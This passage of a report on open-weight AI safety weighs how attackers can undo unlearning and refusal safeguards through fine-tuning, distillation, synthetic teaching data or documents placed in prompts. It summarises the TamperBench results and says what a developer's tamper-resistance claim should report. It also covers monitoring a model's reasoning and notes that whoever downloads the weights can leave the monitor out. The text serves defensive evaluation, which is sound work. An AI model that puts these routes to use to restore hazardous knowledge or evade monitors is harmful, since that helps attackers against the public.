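attacker's cost = the lowest of (defeating the resistance, distilling the model, training a new model, adapting another public model)

Suppose a new defence raises the cost of fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model directly to $10 million. Distillation still costs $1.8 million, so the defence adds no more than $1.8 million to the attacker's costs, however strong it becomes. If an equally capable model without the defence is already public, the attacker can fine-tune that one for $200 and has no reason to distil.

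This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. A release that only repeats abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds very little risk. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each open-weight release with existing tools and models, and they note that most current evaluations don't do this systematically.

By this reasoning, distillation matters most when the guarded model is clearly better than every unguarded public model. But a student usually loses some of its teacher's ability, and if it loses more than the guarded model's lead, the attacker would do better to use the best unguarded model.

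The marginal argument has a weakness when many developers rely on it, because each can point to the others' models and conclude that one more release changes little. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own, so they want developers to also review the cumulative trend.

The comparison also has to cover the dangerous subject, not just general ability. A rival model may match the guarded one on MMLU but contain far less or far more knowledge of virology. If it contains more, it gives attackers another way to undo the guarded model's unlearning.

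### What lasting forgetting does not prevent

Even if Unlearn-and-Distill works perfectly, leaving the student with no more knowledge of a dangerous subject than an oracle has, the student can still learn the subject from new data. How long that takes depends on what the student has already learned. An English-only model takes a fairly long time to learn Korean, while Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up on biomedical text almost at once.

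An attacker could use a second model that still has the forbidden knowledge to write explanations and exercises, then use them to train a model that lacks it. This would avoid much of the work of collecting documents, though the second model's mistakes would pass into the training data. It would make sense only if the model being trained were better at something else the attacker needed, such as reasoning or long technical tasks, because otherwise the attacker could use the second model directly. Nobody appears to have tried this on a student made by Unlearn-and-Distill.

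The attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering correctly even when the prompt included the abstract. But this protection is in the weights, and fine-tuning removed it.

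It is unclear how much an attacker gains from supplying a model with documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for dangerous material could read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model may need some knowledge of a subject to search it well, since human experts find answers online more effectively than novices do. If so, a model without that knowledge would be less useful even with web access. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

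### Could a capable model work out what it has forgotten?

A model that reasons well might reconstruct knowledge it never learned. In the simplest case, it might work out multiplication from repeated addition. Lee's team expects this objection and offers several answers.

They first argue that reasoning about a field is harder without knowledge and experience of it, so forgetting should at least slow the model down. This is plausible, but the argument includes no estimate of the delay, and a delay of a few minutes would not protect much.

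The team also expects a period when models are dangerous enough to justify unlearning but can't yet reconstruct what they have lost. The length of that period depends on the subject and on how fast reasoning improves. A developer can't withdraw open weights when the period ends. The published model won't get better at reasoning on its own, but users may find better ways to prompt it, equip it with tools or train it further.

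They also answer that a model will need more reasoning steps or more tools if it has to reconstruct dangerous knowledge, which makes misuse easier to detect. Lee suggests monitoring the model's written reasoning and stopping it when it starts to reconstruct a forbidden subject. This could help a company that runs its own model, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the monitor out.

Their strongest answer concerns specific facts. Reasoning alone can't reveal which security measures protect a particular data centre, because that depends on choices people made. Much hazardous biology also depends on the results of particular experiments, which a model would have to look up or repeat. General principles and standard methods are easier to reconstruct. A claim based on the model's ignorance is therefore more convincing for a list of specific facts than for a broad skill.

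### What current evaluations test

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, none of which is distillation. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model on data ranging from harmless text to examples designed to break its safeguards. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

For each model and attack, the researchers searched 40 settings for the most harmful result, counting only those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. They scored answers to dangerous requests on a scale from zero for a refusal to one for specific and convincing help. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro,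 compared with 45% for the ordinary version.

The limit on lost ability would also be useful in a test of distillation. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model that has lost that much ability might comply with a dangerous request but give useless advice, and a distilled student could have the same problem.

Hossain and colleagues also show how much the attacker's budget affects the result. They tried a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of Booster or the other defence they tuned brought any model's score below 0.82. A developer could give a very misleading picture of the model by reporting only the low score, even though that score is accurate.

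Hossain and colleagues' experiments cover only refusals, so they don't show how the same attacks would affect a model that lacks the knowledge. The software can test such models, but the researchers left that for later.

Tse and colleagues come closer to counting distillation. Their framework calls for a worst-case analysis that covers everything a user could do to a weight-level safeguard, including distillation, fine-tuning, steering, editing, pruning, quantization, merging and inserting backdoors. They don't explain how to run the distillation test, though, so a developer would have to choose the student's size, the amount of text and what to measure afterwards.

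Few developers report even the simpler tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had attacked it with fine-tuning before release and published the results.

### How to tell ignorance from resistance

Anyone claiming tamper resistance should above all establish whether the model lacks the capability or still has it behind some form of resistance. To help distinguish these cases, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of biology papers. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve.

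General articles can teach a model very little specialised virology, so if its virology knowledge returns after training on them, most of it must already have been in the weights. A failure to recover the knowledge this way does not show that it is gone, because a stronger attack might still recover it from a well-protected model. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods.

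The table shows what each test should find in a model that lacks the knowledge and in one that has it but resists fine-tuning. The distillation row is a prediction, because nobody has run the full test on a protected large model.

| Test | Model that lacks the knowledge | Model that hides the knowledge and resists fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Nothing comes back | The knowledge comes back if the resistance fails |
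| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | The attacker has to teach the subject | Training stalls or ruins the model, if the resistance holds |
| Distilling into a fresh network | The student is about as ignorant | The student loses the resistance, and most of the knowledge if the outputs hide it well |
| Supplying documents in the prompt | The model can use them | Resistance to training gives no protection |

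Filtering training data prevents some dangers better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge, so removing documents does much less to prevent it. A developer who claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge should therefore name that knowledge and not describe the model as safe in general.

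### What a developer's claim should state

An adequate claim for a 14-billion-parameter model that has unlearned virology might contain the following:

- **Basis:** the model lacks the knowledge, and its developer does not rely on resistance to fine-tuning.
- **Fine-tuning:** the attacks used up to 305 million tokens of biology papers, as well as questions in the format of the test, at several learning rates and with several optimisers. The claim gives the best result for the attacker and the result for an oracle or a filtered model under the same attacks.
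- **Distillation:** the developer distilled the model into a fresh network and then attacked the student in the same way.
- **Known gaps:** the model can still use documents in its prompt, and people can train it on new data.
- **Comparison:** the claim names the most capable public models without the safeguard and gives their scores on the same questions.

A claim of tamper resistance should state the budget in several units. A number of training steps is hard to interpret without the number of examples in each step. Token counts are also hard to compare, because a model may learn more about a test from a token of a practice question than from a token of a research paper. Computing cost leaves out the price of data. Tse and colleagues also recommend reporting wider uncertainty for an open-weight model than for one behind a company's interface, because safeguards often prove weaker than their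 first tests suggest.

A developer who relies on resistance to fine-tuning needs the distillation test most, but distilling the 14-billion-parameter model at full size would cost about $1.8 million. Training a fresh one-billion-parameter student on 20 billion tokens would cost about $5,500 at the same prices, including the teacher's predictions. The student would be much weaker than its teacher, but fine-tuning it would still show whether it had inherited the resistance.

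Distilling a second student from the pre-safeguard model for comparison would bring the total cost to about $11,000. Outsiders usually can't do this because the developer rarely publishes that model.
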